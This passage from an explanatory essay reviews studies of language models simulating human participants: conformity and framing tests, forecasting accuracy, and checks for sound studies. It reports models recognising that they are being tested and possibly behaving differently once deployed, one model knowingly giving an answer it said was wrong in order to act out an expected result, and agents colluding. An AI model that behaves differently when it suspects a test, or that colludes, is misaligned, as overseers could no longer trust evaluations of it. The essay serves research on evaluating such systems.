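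Bose gave a model the participant's role and had it answer after five scripted responses. The prompt either named the Asch conformity experiment or presented an ordinary group task, and the task used either the familiar lines from Asch's experiment or strings of invented symbols. A second experiment tested framing, the tendency to prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. Bose measured this effect as the percentage choosing the safe option under the gain description minus the percentage under the loss description.

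| | Unnamed, familiar | Unnamed, new | Named, familiar | Named, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, gpt-oss-120B (%) | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 39.2 |
| Conformity, Llama 3.3 70B (%) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conformity, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Framing effect, gpt-oss-120B (points) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 61.9 | 78.7 |

When the prompt didn't name the conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B always ignored the group. When the prompt named it, the model conformed more than twice as often as people do. In some answers it stated the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway, so it evidently hadn't misjudged the lines. It seems instead to have been acting out the result the experiment is famous for.

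Memory of the textbook example can't fully explain the framing result, because the effect was larger with new content. However, Bose used only one familiar and one new scenario, so the increase may be specific to those two. The experiment's name could also work as an instruction, since "conformity experiment" names the expected behaviour. Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name to separate these explanations. If a conformity task called an anchoring study stopped producing conformity, the words in the name would matter more than the structure of the task.

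Naming an experiment doesn't always produce its famous result. The sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, was almost completely absent whether or not the prompt named it. In the anchoring experiment, the model was given an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity. Whether or not the prompt named the experiment, the number had no effect when the model already had the answer, but the model nearly copied it when the quantity was invented. Copying may have been sensible in that case, since the model had no other information.

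A short persona could matter as much as the name. A sentence describing the model as skeptical and comfortable with disagreement eliminated conformity in all three models, and it reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B when the experiment was named. A researcher who adds personalities to make a simulation more realistic could therefore easily determine its result.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

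A check by Cobben and colleagues seems to contradict the audit. They used another model to check 2,666 reasoning records from models playing their high-stakes scenarios, and it flagged signs of test awareness in only 9, or 0.34 percent.

The two numbers measure different things. The auditors asked models directly what a study was about, while Cobben and colleagues looked for models that raised the possibility of a test unprompted and changed their behaviour to pass it. A model may be able to say what a study is testing when asked, but still respond to the study without considering that. Cobben and colleagues also kept terms such as "payoff" out of their stories, so a defence minister's dilemma may be harder to identify than a standard public goods game.

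Recognition may have had an effect even if it rarely appears in the reasoning, because a model can recognise a situation without mentioning it. In addition, 1,177 of the 2,666 records contained only summaries of the reasoning. The rate also depends on the scenario and the model. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often expressed suspicion in Lynch and colleagues' research scenario.

Even if models often recognise an experiment when asked, this does not show that recognition shapes their choices. gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the unnamed version of Bose's line task, although the design is one of the most famous in psychology. Bose did not test for recognition, however, so the model may not have recognised the task.

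In experiments on social labels, a model's recognition of the game is a problem mainly when it differs between versions. If a model identifies the Prisoner's Dilemma equally well in a village and in a stock exchange, recognition alone can't explain why it cooperates more in the village. But a model may miss the game in a detailed story about neighbours and recognise it in a shorter business prompt. It might then defect in the business version because it remembers the textbook solution, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the defection to the business setting.

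### Do simulations predict people?

A simulation with artificial features could still predict human behaviour well. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) sets out the idea behind much of this work. Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person with certain preferences who always acts on them rationally. The paper proposes *Homo silicus*, a language model that is given preferences and a situation in words and then makes a choice.

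In one example, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of people in a 1986 study called this unfair. GPT-4 agents with left-wing views always agreed, while conservative and libertarian agents were more accepting. This political pattern is plausible, but the 1986 study reported too little about its participants to check it. The agents' answers were also suspiciously uniform. In about half of the combinations of political view and price, all 100 answers were identical.

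The researchers checked for memorisation by translating the question into ten languages and replacing the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday. The main effects persisted. Horton and colleagues still recommend using simulations mostly to explore ideas and pilot experiments, and confirming the results with human data.

A harder test is to compare simulated people with the particular people they represent. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used information about each person to predict their answers to a social survey and their choices in five economic games. The table compares these predictions with simple guesses and with the participants' own answers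 two weeks later. Game errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched (%) | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 0.29 |
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3 | 0.28 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.21 |

Demographics were hardly better for predicting survey answers than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews helped considerably with the survey but not with the games, which included a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and a dictator game. In the games, the simulated players made choices too close to those that would earn them the most money. So simulations of individuals added least in the kind of game that researchers most often use to study social labels.

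Park and colleagues also simulated five published experiments. The simulated effect sizes correlated strongly with the real ones (0.92), but they were typically 4.9 times too large, even when the simulations used interviews and survey answers. A simulation like this might correctly identify the best of several policies while greatly exaggerating its benefit. Five experiments are a small sample, though, and in the one with no detectable effect among people, some simulations produced a significant increase and others a significant decrease.

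Larger studies suggest that models can predict many simple effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and 476 effects from 70 US survey experiments. Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. This matters for institutional framing because the effect of a label often depends on a role, a rule or what the other players do.

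### Predictions in new settings

A simulation that reproduces an old experiment may have been adjusted until it fitted. Manning and Horton (2025) give an example in *General Social Agents*. Suppose people dividing $20 usually offer between $6 and $9. An agent instructed to offer a random amount in that range matches them, but its instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. An agent described as "self-interested but fair" might match the $20 offers and still make a sensible offer with $5.

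The researchers tested this idea with a game in which each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. A player who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. One who expects this asks for 19, and one who expects 19 asks for 18. They told GPT-4o agents to reason to different depths, then chose the mixture of agents that best matched data from fewer than 200 people.

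In one study, researchers created 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the study's AI agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Because the games were drawn at random, these results should hold across the whole set. But all the games came from a single design, and each person played only once, so the results provide little evidence about a market or a town where customs develop over time.

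Manning and Horton also tried agents based on historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these agents matched human behaviour in one version of the original game but not in others. A persona that makes a simulated town look realistic might therefore stop working when the rules change.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models only on studies that appeared after their training data ended, so that they could not recall the results. The models read researchers' plans for experiments and predicted the effects without web access. GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions for 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers was used as the forecast. The model's stated ranges were also informative, since its errors were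 larger where it gave a wider range.

This is strong evidence that current models have learned a great deal about how people respond to economic programmes. But GPT-6 Astra made its forecasts as an expert would, without simulating any people. A model that can forecast how villagers will share water may behave quite differently when it plays a villager.

### Predicting people or predicting agents

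A company that wants agents to negotiate with its suppliers needs to know what those agents will do, whether or not they behave like people. A simulation that fails to predict human behaviour can still help with this. In Park and colleagues' economic games, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was too focused on earnings to be a good substitute for the participants, but anyone deploying the same model to play a customer or a buyer would want to know about that tendency.

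Some of the audit's criteria also apply differently when the aim is to predict the behaviour of agents rather than people. A simulated town populated by copies of one model represents a human community poorly, but it is realistic for a company that runs fifty copies of the same agent. An instruction to maximise profit may spoil a study of whether agents become greedy by themselves, but a test of the company's agents should include it if their real prompt does. *The PIMMUR Principles* accordingly exempts studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves.

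The possibility that an agent recognises the test remains a problem for both purposes. If it does, but would not mistake its real job for a test, it may behave differently on the job.

Using a simulation to predict how AI agents will behave also requires its own evidence. The same prohibition on collusion lowered the average collusion score of Grok's agents and raised that of GPT-5 Mini's, so results from one model may not hold for another. The simulation should use the same model as the planned system, with the same prompt, tools, memory and other agents. The best evidence would come from comparing the simulation with records of deployed agents doing the same work. Moltbook provides plenty of records, but no matching simulation made in advance to compare them with.

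### Checks for a good study

The researchers who simulated the drought town would first have to decide whether they want to predict townspeople or agents that manage water. They need data from real droughts to predict townspeople, or a limited trial of the actual system to predict agents.

They should then remove every sentence the simulation can run without and see whether the agents still save water. If the agents stop saving water without the line about considerate neighbours, the study has mostly measured whether agents obey that line. Reversing the line, as the auditors did with confirmation bias, would show how strongly agents follow it.

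Researchers can check whether the model recognises the experiment by showing the prompts to a separate copy and asking what the study is testing. They should also read the agents' reasoning, and run versions with the right name, no name and a wrong name, in familiar and invented settings. The auditors also suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. A model that has read nothing written after 1930 can't know the results of experiments from the 1950s, though it may be a poor guide to modern people or current agents.

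Researchers should run the town simulation many times, on several models, and with rewordings unrelated to water or neighbours. Each run counts as one observation, however many residents the town has.

Studies should also report how often models refuse to answer. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version, it refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona and about 2 percent of the time with either of two personas. If refusals had been left out, the remaining answers would not have been comparable, because far more had been removed from the runs without a persona. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software did not recognise their curly apostrophes and counted them as unreadable.

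If the aim is to predict human behaviour, the researchers should also compare the simulation with a simpler method. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring how many human observations an ordinary algorithm needs before it predicts as well as the language model. If an algorithm fitted to a survey of thirty households would predict water use just as well, the simulated town adds little. Whichever target they choose, the researchers should publish their predictions before they see the real data, so that they cannot adjust the town to match it.
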